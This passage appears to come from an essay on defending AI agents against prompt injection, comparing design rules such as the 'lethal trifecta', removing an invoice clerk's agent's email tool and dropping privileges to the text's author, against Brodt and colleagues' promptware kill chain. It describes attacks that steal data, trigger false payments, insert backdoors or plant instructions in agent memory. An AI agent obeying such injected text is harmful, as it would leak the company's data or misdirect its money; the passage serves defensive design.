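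The clerk's agent has all three, because it reads invoices, opens contracts and sends emails. The company could remove the agent's email tool and have the clerk send queries to suppliers. The company can check this arrangement before the agent runs, whereas a filter has to recognise each new attack. But the company has to find every channel that could carry data out, including links that the user's browser loads automatically and accounts on approved sites such as GitHub.

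The rule covers only data theft. Based on the outcomes listed in the promptware paper, 20 of the 36 cases involved stealing data. Others involved running an attacker's code, moving money or inserting a backdoor into software, none of which requires the full combination. For example, the clerk's agent could still pay the wrong account without its email tool.

Under a broader rule, which David C takes from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, an agent's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. A stranger can't open the company's contracts or prepare its payments, so an agent reading a stranger's invoice shouldn't be able to either. This would stop both the theft and the false payment, but it would also stop the agent from doing its job. The Record reports that the person who proposed the idea acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities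 of AI agents". SEAgent's main rule is a milder version that still lets the agent read files and take minor actions after it has seen unverified text.

Brodt and colleagues would probably accept these rules as part of their defence. They cite the lethal trifecta, and restricting an agent's permitted actions is one of their ways to break the chain. They would probably reply that the rules aren't enough for agents whose work requires the forbidden combination, and that removing an outside channel doesn't remove what an attacker has already stored. If the company later restores the email tool to the clerk's agent, an instruction planted in the agent's memory months earlier could take effect. Reviewing persistence would prompt the company to clear that memory first.

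The reply is sound, but it gives the chain a smaller role than the original argument did. A company can apply the design rules without predicting an attack's route, and the rules also protect against attacks that skip the middle stages. It makes sense to start with the rules and use the chain to look for gaps they leave.
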